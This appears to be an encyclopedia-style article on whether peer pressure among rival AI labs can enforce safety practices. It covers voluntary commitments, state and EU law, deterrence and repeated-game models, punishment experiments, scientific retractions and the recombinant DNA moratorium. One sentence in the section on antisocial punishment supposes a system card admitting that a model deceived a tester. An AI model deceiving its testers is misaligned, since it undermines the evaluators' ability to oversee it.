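# Peer pressure between rival AI labs as an informal way to enforce safety practices

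## What is peer pressure between AI labs, and what would count as enforcement?

Peer pressure between AI labs is the informal influence that companies building advanced AI systems have on one another's safety work. For example, a researcher might publicly criticise a rival's product launch, a company might copy a competitor's testing method, or an engineer might turn down a job because of the employer's safety record. None of this requires a law or a regulator. People disagree about whether peer pressure can hold a company to a practice that requires substantial money or time, and the disagreement is hard to settle while "enforcement" can mean anything from setting a good example to imposing a fine.

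Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They compete for the same customers and researchers, which gives them a reason to cut corners. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark described this as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer to release only safe systems, but each may believe it can't wait if others will reach the market first. They thought trust could spiral up or down, because seeing one company take care can give others the confidence to do the same, and seeing it defect can persuade them to stop.

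In what the industry calls a race to the top, a successful lab with good safety practices leads its rivals to adopt them too. In a race to the bottom, each lab cuts safety effort because its rivals do or might. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses both terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and hopes for a race to the top.

### The practices at stake

A safety practice is something a lab does to reduce or disclose risk. Four such practices come up often in arguments between labs, and some are much more burdensome than others.

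A system card, which some labs call a model card, is a document a lab publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. It takes staff time to write, and it shows rivals and journalists where the model fails. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, a lab might promise to tighten its security once a model can give expert help with a biological weapon. Outside testing means letting people the lab does not employ examine a model, usually before release. It ranges from a short period of supervised access to embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab with nearly the same access as employees. Delaying a training run or a release is usually the most expensive of these practices, because the lab loses sales and falls behind its rivals while it waits. Amodei uses the word "pacing" for a sustained version of this,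 in which labs slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Any of these can become a norm, which is a shared expectation about conduct that others disapprove of breaking, whether or not it is written down. The AI companies wrote much of this down early, at the invitation of governments.

### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more had signed by July 2024. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits companies to internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and to a public report, with safety evaluations, for every significant new release.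 The commitments initially covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and they were to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

The next set went further. Sixteen organisations, including xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below its threshold, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, this commits them to the most expensive safety practice. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

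California turned part of this into law in September 2025. In the preamble to *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, legislators found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them, which they can do in a system card. Failure to publish is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe.

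SB 53 lets each lab decide what its framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this design as trusting companies to devise their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. A lab can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. No Californian law requires a lab to undergo an audit or sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). State officials recommended both in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not binding. Illinois has a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

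The European Union has stronger tools. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

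The US government still relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

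### Four channels of pressure

Rivals can put pressure on a lab through public criticism, through matching, through its staff and customers, and through joint statements.

In a 2019 piece for OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Clark advised companies to commend those that keep to safety standards and criticize those that don't. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made such criticisms in 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Public criticism of this kind is a peer sanction, a penalty that one lab or its staff imposes on another for breaking a norm. Its effect depends mostly on how other people respond. If recruits, customers, investors or officials learn of the conduct and trust the lab less, the lab suffers a reputational sanction, whether a rival or a newspaper reported the conduct first.

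Matching means adopting a safety practice after a rival has adopted it. It can happen without any lab complaining, because once one lab publishes a document, customers of competing labs can ask why those labs have not. Approving of a rival's practice is easier than matching it. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and asked governments to make other labs do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), which required no sacrifice from either.

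Staff and customers put pressure on a lab by leaving it, or by declining to work for it or buy from it in the first place. Rivals contribute to this pressure by giving people somewhere else to go. A researcher who resigns does the lab some damage, and also strengthens a competitor if they join one with a better safety record.

When rival labs sign a joint statement, they give later critics a definite text to quote. There is a little evidence on whether such statements change behaviour. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six top scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Regular contact may lead companies to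 hold one another to their commitments, but it is at least as likely that the companies with the largest safety teams both joined the Forum and had more to report.

### Conscience, watchdogs and the state

A lab may also behave well for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as its leaders' belief in the practice. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always put a substantial fraction of its effort into studying and addressing AI risks. If so, peer pressure doesn't explain that work, though the work can still put pressure on a rival by embarrassing it into action.

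Watchdogs are the evaluators, journalists and academics who do not build frontier models. They can find breaches that competitors cannot see, but Karpf doubts that they can make a lab comply on their own. Karpf argues that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose fines, whereas evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill would come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The objection applies even more strongly to peer pressure, since a lab that can dismiss its evaluators can ignore a competitor even more easily. Amodei does not rely on example alone either, since he also asks governments to bind the other labs.

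State enforcement is hard to separate from other kinds of pressure, because even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company that breaks a public commitment could face the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices. A lab that keeps its word because it fears the commission is responding to law, even if its rivals also complain. Under SB 53, a large developer could also be fined for not publishing a system card, so publishing one today is weak evidence of peer pressure. Better evidence comes from the years before the law, or from practices that American law still leaves to the labs, such as holding back a release.

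### What enforcement requires

Peer pressure amounts to enforcement when there is a clear standard, someone can detect a breach, the sanction harms the lab more than the breach benefits it, and someone is willing to impose that sanction. The early voluntary promises fell short on all four conditions.

In 2023 companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", a standard too vague for anyone to say when a company had failed to meet it. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies on them.

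Detection was no better, because the White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence of protection, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as a negligent one. A rival judging from outside faces the same difficulty.

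To deter a breach, a sanction must be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. Let *g* be what the lab gains from a breach, *s* what the sanction would cost it, and *p* the probability that someone notices the breach and imposes the sanction. A lab that cares only about money will keep to the norm when *p* × *s* is greater than *g*. Suppose an early release is worth $50 million and a public row would cost $200 million in lost contracts. If the chance of a row is one in five, the expected cost is $40 million, which is less than the lab gains by releasing early.

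Enforcement also requires someone willing to act, and without that even a fairly clear breach can go unanswered. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By the following April, three of them had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves". Rival labs also have a reason to stay quiet, because criticizing another lab invites scrutiny of their own records.

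To count as enforcement, the pressure must also have caused the lab to act. Wang and colleagues could not tell from public information whether companies had changed anything because of their pledges, and they urged that future commitments require signatories to report this. A reversal soon after a complaint suggests that the pressure caused it. A record of the lab's reasons is better evidence, but outsiders rarely see one.

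### An invented case: the missing system card

Imagine five labs in a country that has no law on system cards. One lab begins to publish a card with each model, and three others follow within a year, mostly because their business customers have started to ask for one. The fifth, Lab E, releases its model without a card. Nobody complains, no customer leaves, and Lab E does the same with its next model. The practice has spread without enforcement, even though a survey would find four labs in five following it and might suggest a strong norm. The labs that publish have commercial reasons to do so, and Lab E has faced no consequences for not publishing.

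In a second version of the case, researchers at three rival labs condemn the omission after the release, two candidates whom Lab E wanted take jobs with those rivals and say why, and a bank postpones a contract. Three weeks later Lab E publishes a card, and a leaked message shows that its executives did so to stop the losses. This counts as enforcement because everyone knew what the norm required, anyone could see the breach, and rivals imposed losses that far exceeded the few days of staff time Lab E had saved and led it to publish. If the leaked message had shown that the card was always due in the third week, the case would fail the causal test.

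Even enforcing the norm can leave the risk unchanged. Lab E's staff test the model when it is already in use and find that it gives real help to a would-be hacker. They report this in the card but change nothing, because the norm requires a document, not a safeguard. The model remains as dangerous as it was at release unless someone, such as a customer or an official, reads the card and acts on it.

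## When can peer sanctions keep a costly norm in place?

If a lab that cares only about money follows a norm when *p* × *s* ≥ *g*, the smallest sanction that deters a breach is *g*/*p*, the gain from the breach divided by the chance of being sanctioned for it.

Suppose a lab saves $20 million by skipping a safety practice. If the practice is publishing a system card, nearly everyone who follows the industry will notice that the card is missing. If the probability of detection, *p*, is 0.9, a sanction of about $22 million is enough to deter the lab. If the lab instead secretly cuts its internal tests short, *p* might be 0.1, and the sanction has to reach $200 million, about nine times as much, even though the lab saves the same amount.

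If rivals notice nine in ten missing cards but complain about only half of those, *p* falls to 0.45 and the necessary sanction doubles to about $44 million. More expensive practices require larger sanctions. If a delay would cost a lab $1 billion and rivals had an even chance of catching a refusal to wait, the sanction would have to be $2 billion. Criticism alone is unlikely to do that much damage unless large customers or investors leave because of it.

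### Rivals that meet again

Labs release new models every few months, so a lab that breaks a norm is affected by how its rivals behave afterwards. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. In the example below, two labs each decide whether to keep or break a safety norm. Each cell lists Lab A's payoff for the period, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B keeps the norm | Lab B breaks it |
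|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps the norm** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the labs face this choice only once, each does better by breaking the norm whatever the other does, so each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the game repeats, and both labs keep to the norm until one detects a breach by the other. After that, both break it for good. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on the next period compared with the current one. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today.

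A lab that breaks the norm gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. With probability *p* its rival finds out, and from the next period on the lab earns 1 where it would have earned 3. It therefore loses 2 in every later period, and the value of that loss today is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). The lab keeps to the norm if

*p* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

This is the deterrence condition again, with lost cooperation as the sanction. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/2 gives *p*δ ≥ 1 − δ, and so

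δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

When detection is certain, cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.5. If rivals catch only a quarter of breaches, δ must be at least 0.8, and if they catch a tenth, it must be at least about 0.91. These thresholds apply when a lab can't infer a breach from its own falling sales, which is a reasonable assumption if sales fluctuate for many other reasons.

δ depends on both a lab's patience and the chance that there will be a next period worth competing in. If a lab values next period's money at 95% of today's and sees a 30% chance that one company will have won the race outright by then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and cooperation requires rivals to catch at least half of all breaches. If the chance of a final winner is 50%, δ drops to 0.475 and even certain detection isn't enough to sustain cooperation. A race with one winner also makes cheating more valuable. If the payoff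 to a lone breaker rises from 5 to 8 because a head start could decide the race, the minimum δ under perfect detection rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody ever wins for good, although much discussion of AI races assumes a finish line. A perpetual race would keep δ high. The paper adds that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single game, where the threat of later retaliation has little effect. Enforcement therefore depends on which of these futures the labs' executives expect, since they act on those expectations.

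When Lab B punishes Lab A by abandoning its own safety practice, the public bears part of the punishment. Other labs can suffer too. *When Punishment Pays* explains that in larger groups, members cannot punish one defector by withdrawing cooperation without damaging cooperation across the whole group. If B stops testing its models because A stopped, then C, D and E face a second careless competitor, although they did nothing wrong. Public criticism and hiring away a rival's staff target the defector more precisely, but they burden whoever carries them out.

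### Who pays for the criticism?

A lab that criticises a rival spends its executives' time, may lose a business partner and invites questions about its own record. Call that cost *k*. Let *B* be the benefit to all the labs together if the norm survives, *f* the critic's share of that benefit, and *q* the amount by which its criticism raises the chance of survival. The lab will speak up if

*q* × *f* × *B* > *k*.

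The labs as a group would want a lab to speak up whenever *q* × *B* > *k*, which is much easier to satisfy than the lab's own condition. Suppose the norm is worth a total of $100 million to five labs that benefit equally, criticism raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points, and the critic would pay $15 million. The expected benefit to the group is $50 million, but each lab's share is only $10 million, which is less than the critic's cost. Each lab therefore stays silent and hopes that another will speak up.

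Second-order free riding means leaving others to bear the burden of punishing those who break a norm. A lab can do this even if it follows every safety practice itself. In theory, those who follow the norm but never punish do better than those who do both, so punishers should become rare, and the norm should then collapse because no one enforces it.

Inequality between labs can help keep the norm in place. A lab that receives 40% of the benefit gains $20 million, so it will criticise the offender even if no other lab does. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models punishers who pay to punish defectors because they recover benefits the defectors had taken from them. A lab losing business customers to a less careful rival has a similar motive. Because that motive is obvious, customers or officials may dismiss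 a justified complaint as marketing.

### Punishment in the laboratory

People punish more readily than this arithmetic predicts. The best-known evidence comes from Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round to keep or invest in a shared project. Each token invested paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the investor got back only 0.4. Each student earned 32 tokens if everyone invested everything and 20 if nobody invested.

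The game ended there in half of the rounds, but in the other half players saw what each member had invested and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10% and the points cost the punisher from 1 token for one to 30 tokens for ten. If all players were selfish, none would spend money on punishment, so the option should have made no difference.

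In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, average investment was 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. The gap widened over time. By the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2 tokens, and 82.5% of players in the groups with punishment invested everything they had. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, punishment worked less well but still raised average investment from 3.7 tokens to 11.5. In the fixed groups, players punished for investing less than the full amount raised their investment in the next round 89% of the time.

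In the opening round, groups with the punishment option earned about 40% less than groups without it, because players invested cautiously and spent a lot on punishing one another. Fixed groups with the option were earning more than those without it by the fourth round, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. Players seldom had to punish one another once the threat was credible.

Players punished even in the last round, when they could gain nothing from a target's better behaviour, and in extra sessions where no two people ever met twice. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine that they and two group members had invested between 14 and 18 tokens while a fourth had invested 2. The median rating of anger and annoyance towards the fourth person was 6 on a seven-point scale.

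In 2002 the same two economists published a version of the experiment with a simpler price for punishment, which Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* summarises for students. Players could give up one unit of money to take three units from another player. Contributions again rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

Anger may explain why second-order free riding is less of an obstacle among people than in theory. Researchers can get angry at a competitor and criticise it in public before anyone has calculated whether doing so is worthwhile. Companies don't get angry, so individual employees are more plausible enforcers than their employers. Relying on employees also makes enforcement fragile, because an employer can tell them to stop.

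Unlike these fines, most criticism between labs takes no money directly from the target. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) tested whether disapproval works without a fine. Students at Purdue University and in Lyon played the same investment game for ten rounds without sanctions, ten with them and ten more without. Some groups could impose fines, while others could only give each member 0 to 10 points of disapproval, which cost the sender and the target nothing.

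Disapproval raised average investment from 6.55 tokens to 8.97, and fines raised it from 6.03 to 11.14. The two groups' investments did not differ significantly in the first five rounds, but by the last round of the sanctioning phase the groups with fines were investing more. When the experimenters removed the sanctions, investment fell in all 23 groups, so the players had not formed a habit of cooperation that could survive without the possibility of sanctions.

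With fines, a player who received a single point tended to invest more in the next round. With disapproval alone, players tended to do so only after receiving more than 15 of the 30 possible points, which took at least two critics because each could give at most 10. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval when they see some consensus behind it, though they describe the link between points and later investment as a correlation. If the pattern holds for AI labs, one competitor's complaint about a missing system card will achieve little, but similar complaints from two or three might achieve a good deal.

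The effect of disapproval also depended on players staying in the same group. When players could express disapproval, those who changed groups every round invested an average of 4.97 tokens, compared with 8.97 in the fixed groups. Labs are closer to the fixed groups, because the same few companies deal with one another for years.

### When punishment hits the cooperators

Free riders received most of the punishment in all these experiments, but that pattern isn't universal. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the investment game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Players stayed in fixed groups of four and could pay one token to remove three from another player. The study measured how often players punished someone who had invested at least as much as the punisher had, which the paper calls antisocial punishment.

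Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and common in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat. In Boston, average investment was 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it. In Athens, it was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players invested (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly increase cooperation.

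Revenge is the most likely reason players punished people who had cooperated. The more punishment players had received in one round, the more they spent on punishing cooperators in the next. They never learned who had punished them, but presumably guessed that it was the people who had invested a lot.

An AI lab that is criticised by its rivals knows who they are, and its obvious reply is to attack their records. Careful labs are the easiest to attack because they disclose more. If a lab publishes a system card admitting that its model deceived a tester, rivals can quote the admission, but they can't quote a similar one from a lab that never ran the test. After a few such exchanges, every lab would learn to disclose less, and the norm would be weaker than if no lab had criticised another.

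Herrmann and colleagues also compared their results with surveys and governance data. Antisocial punishment was heavier where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. They conclude that informal sanctions and formal law complement each other, contrary to the common view that informal sanctions replace law where it is missing. The data come from sixteen groups of students, so they are weak evidence about regulating companies. Still, the finding counts against the hope that peer pressure will be strongest where no law backs it.

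*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* points out that players can also use punishment to defend a harmful norm. Frontier labs have norms about speed and secrecy as well as safety. If engineers across the industry mock a company for holding back a model, that is also a peer sanction, and the deterrence condition is the same whether the norm is good or bad.

### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

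The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the arrangements that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions. A first or minor offence drew a small penalty, and repeated or more serious offences drew larger ones. The people who watched for offences were usually fellow users or answered to them.

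Ostrom also studied sanctions in a 1992 laboratory experiment with James Walker and Roy Gardner. Players shared a common resource, stayed in the same groups and could pay to punish one another. According to Fehr and Gächter, the players based their punishment on each person's record.

In the repeated game above, by contrast, one detected breach ends cooperation for good. That is the most severe threat the players can make, and it is dangerous when rivals make mistakes. If they wrongly believe they have seen a breach in one period out of ten, cooperation will last ten periods on average and then never return. Askell and colleagues make the related point that forgiveness can stop a misreading from starting a spiral of distrust between two companies. A small first penalty also lowers *k*, because a private phone call burdens a critic far less than a public row. This makes critics less tempted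 to leave the job to someone else.

Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, can fail to deter a first offence. Suppose the lab that saves $20 million by not publishing a system card loses only $5 million through embarrassment the first time. If it cares only about money, it will skip the first card. Small penalties work on labs that made an honest mistake or that are willing to comply as long as others do, and they show the rest that the next penalty will be larger. Failing to deter the first offence is acceptable for a system card, because the lab can publish it late. But graduated sanctions are a poor way to deal with a company that is about to release the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, since no later penalty will get the weights back.

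### What makes AI companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning directly to AI developers. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, though the companies can still compete in everything else.

Their analysis starts from a game that the companies play once. Let *t* be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will keep to the norm. The company will keep to it as well if

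*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *d*.

Here *a* is a lab's payoff if both labs keep to the norm, *b* if it alone keeps to it, *c* if it alone breaks it and *d* if both break it. Cooperation becomes more likely with high trust (a larger *t*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (less to lose from keeping to the norm alone, so a larger *b*), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*).

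With the payoffs from the table (*a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1), the condition becomes 3*t* > 4*t* + 1, which no probability can satisfy, so trust alone can't sustain the norm. If a lone breaker can expect a sanction worth 3, *c* falls to 2 and the condition becomes 3*t* > *t* + 1. A lab will then keep to the norm if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If customers also reward a lab that keeps to the norm alone, so that *b* rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold drops to one in three.

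So a sanction too small to guarantee good behaviour can still make it worthwhile for the labs to trust each other. But it can't restore a norm that both labs have already abandoned, because neither is then in a position to complain, and each gets 1 for continuing to break the norm but only 0 or 0.5 for returning to it alone.

Two examples from OpenAI's summary of the paper show favourable payoffs in other industries. Manufacturers of USB connectors gain nothing by departing from the standard, because their products would not fit most devices. Electronics firms had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that switched had little to fear from a competitor that didn't. AI safety practices have no such built-in advantage. A model that hasn't been safety-tested works with a customer's software as easily as one that has, and the solder example depended on a law.

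The paper also casts doubt on whether customers will supply the missing penalty. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay less for a dangerous one. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought anything from the company. Both problems reduce *s*, because a rival's criticism hurts most when the target loses sales.

Besides praise and criticism, Askell and colleagues suggest improving the payoffs with economic rewards, legal penalties and privileges such as early access to the newest computing hardware. They recommend that companies open up to one another in stages, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any single stage. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If rivals believed it, such a promise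 would reduce what a careful lab stands to lose by falling behind.

The paper acknowledges several limits of its analysis. Its game gives companies only two choices, although in reality they can invest more or less in safety. A company may also neglect safety because it failed to foresee the consequences, and the threat of a sanction cannot deter an unintended breach. Where an agreement is vague, its parties may disagree about whether anyone has broken it. The paper also makes a pessimistic assumption, that companies care only about profit, which it presents as a worst case rather than an accurate description.

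### A handful of unequal firms

Peer sanctions ought to work better because there are few frontier labs. Each has a larger stake in the norm than a firm in a crowded industry would, and each knows its rivals well. But the theory and experiments mostly treat the players as equals, and the labs are far from equal.

In the experiments, everyone began each round with the same 20 tokens, and enough punishment could wipe out anyone's earnings for that round. No lab has that much power over another. A market leader whose customers have signed long contracts may lose very little even if every competitor condemns it, while a start-up could lose its next round of funding. The same sanction therefore deters the weakest labs most, although the strongest labs have the most capable models.

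Labs also differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose Lab A has a δ of 0.9 and Lab B, which is running out of money and expects to drop out soon, has a δ of 0.4. B will break the norm even if detection is certain. A can predict this, so however patient A is, it has no reason to comply in the hope that B will too. One lab like B is enough to end an arrangement between two labs, and may end one among five if the others would lose too much by letting it get ahead.

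The size of the gaps between labs also affects whether a costly norm holds. According to Askell and colleagues, close competition between the leading labs makes cooperation harder, because saving a little time can change who leads. A company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so it can more easily keep to a costly norm, but its rivals can do little to force it to.

Players in the experiments could see exactly what everyone had invested and could punish one another anonymously. Labs see little of one another's safety work, and everyone can see who has complained. A lab that rents computing power from a competitor, or hopes to sell to it, will hesitate to criticise it. Any offender has only four possible critics, so if one or two stay silent for these reasons, that could prevent the kind of consensus that made disapproval work for Masclet and colleagues.

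Finally, the experiments had no newcomers. A company that enters the race late, or from a country where the existing labs neither recruit nor sell, has no cooperation to lose and little reputation to protect. Its *s* is close to zero, so a higher chance of detection would barely change its behavior.

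## How well have scientists enforced safety norms on one another?

A scientist who breaks a norm can lose their career, a far larger penalty than the few tokens players risked in the laboratory experiments. That penalty comes mostly from colleagues and competitors, who are often the only people able to judge the work. Science is therefore a closer comparison for AI labs than any experiment with students.

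The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of scientific norms in 1942. He held that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it (universalism), treat findings as common property (which he called communism), put the truth ahead of their own interests (disinterestedness) and test claims before accepting them (organised scepticism). Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton saw disinterestedness as a feature of the institution, not of individual scientists. In this account, scientists behaved well because they knew that other experts would check their work, not because they were unusually honest.

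In *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career researchers with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most subscribed to scientific norms, but on average respondents thought other scientists' behaviour went against those norms more than it followed them. They reported worse behaviour in fields they described as competitive.

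The survey measured impressions, and people often judge colleagues more harshly than themselves, so scientists may behave better than the results suggest. But a low opinion of colleagues can do harm even if it is mistaken, because a scientist who believes that everyone else cuts corners has a reason to do the same, like the distrustful companies in Askell and colleagues' game.

### What a retraction costs

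Journals retract papers, usually because of fraud, plagiarism or an honest mistake, to tell readers to disregard them. They have done this since 1756, according to *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023). Because retractions are public and dated, researchers can measure what happens to the authors afterwards.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a single retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with closely matched papers by other people. There was no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves.

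*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 faculty members who had published in the same journals at the same time. The study counted only citations to papers published before the retraction and on other topics, so that a drop would reflect on the author and not on a discredited line of research. Citations to these papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, and the gap did not close over time. The drop was 17.6% when the retraction was for misconduct and 8.2% when it was for a mistake.

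Azoulay and colleagues explain this as readers revising their opinion of the author. Let *r* be the probability that readers give to the author being reliable, and let α be how many times more often unreliable authors have papers retracted than reliable ones do. After a retraction, Bayes' rule lowers the probability from *r* to

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × α).

A mistake can happen to anyone, so its α is low. Fraud is much stronger evidence about the author, so its α is high. With illustrative values of 2 and 25, the formula gives these results:

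| Reputation before | After a mistake (α = 2) | After fraud (α = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.4% |

A highly respected author loses little from a mistake, because readers attribute it to bad luck, but loses most of that respect after fraud. An author whom readers already distrust has little to lose in either case. The citation data fit this pattern fairly well. Scientists in the top quarter by earlier citations lost significantly more after misconduct than after a mistake. Their losses after misconduct also seemed larger than those of less eminent scientists, but that difference is less certain. If the reputations of AI labs work in the same way, evidence of deception would badly hurt a trusted lab but do little harm to one that nobody trusted.

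These figures compare established scientists on different teams. Azoulay and colleagues also cite work by Jin and others on differences within a team, which found that retraction left a paper's senior authors mostly unharmed but ended some junior authors' careers.

Memon and colleagues also found that inexperienced authors suffered most. Of the retracted authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Because people leave research for many reasons, the researchers matched 2,743 retracted authors with similar scientists who had no retraction, and found that the retracted authors left earlier. The gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online, but about three-quarters of retracted papers attracted none within six months of the retraction. Retracted authors who stayed in research kept and gained more collaborators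 than their matches did, though these collaborators tended to be less senior and less productive.

How well such penalties deter fraud also depends on the chance of getting caught. Journals retract roughly one paper in 10,000, according to Azoulay and colleagues, and nobody knows how many they ought to retract. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) notes that scientists often go on citing retracted papers because they haven't heard of the retraction. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports on a 2025 study which found that organised research fraud was growing faster than journals' efforts to correct it. The gain from a successful fraud is also hard to measure. Scientists caught committing fraud face a substantial penalty, but there's no good evidence that it outweighs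 the temptation.

Retractions mostly enforce honesty, and an honest paper can describe a dangerous experiment. Three episodes in biology are more like the situation AI labs face, because scientists asked one another to hold back work that might harm outsiders.

### Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that held

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a scientist there, telephoned Berg to object that the genes might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. The call took Pollack almost no effort. Berg then consulted other colleagues, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg put the work on hold because he could not say for certain that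 it was safe.

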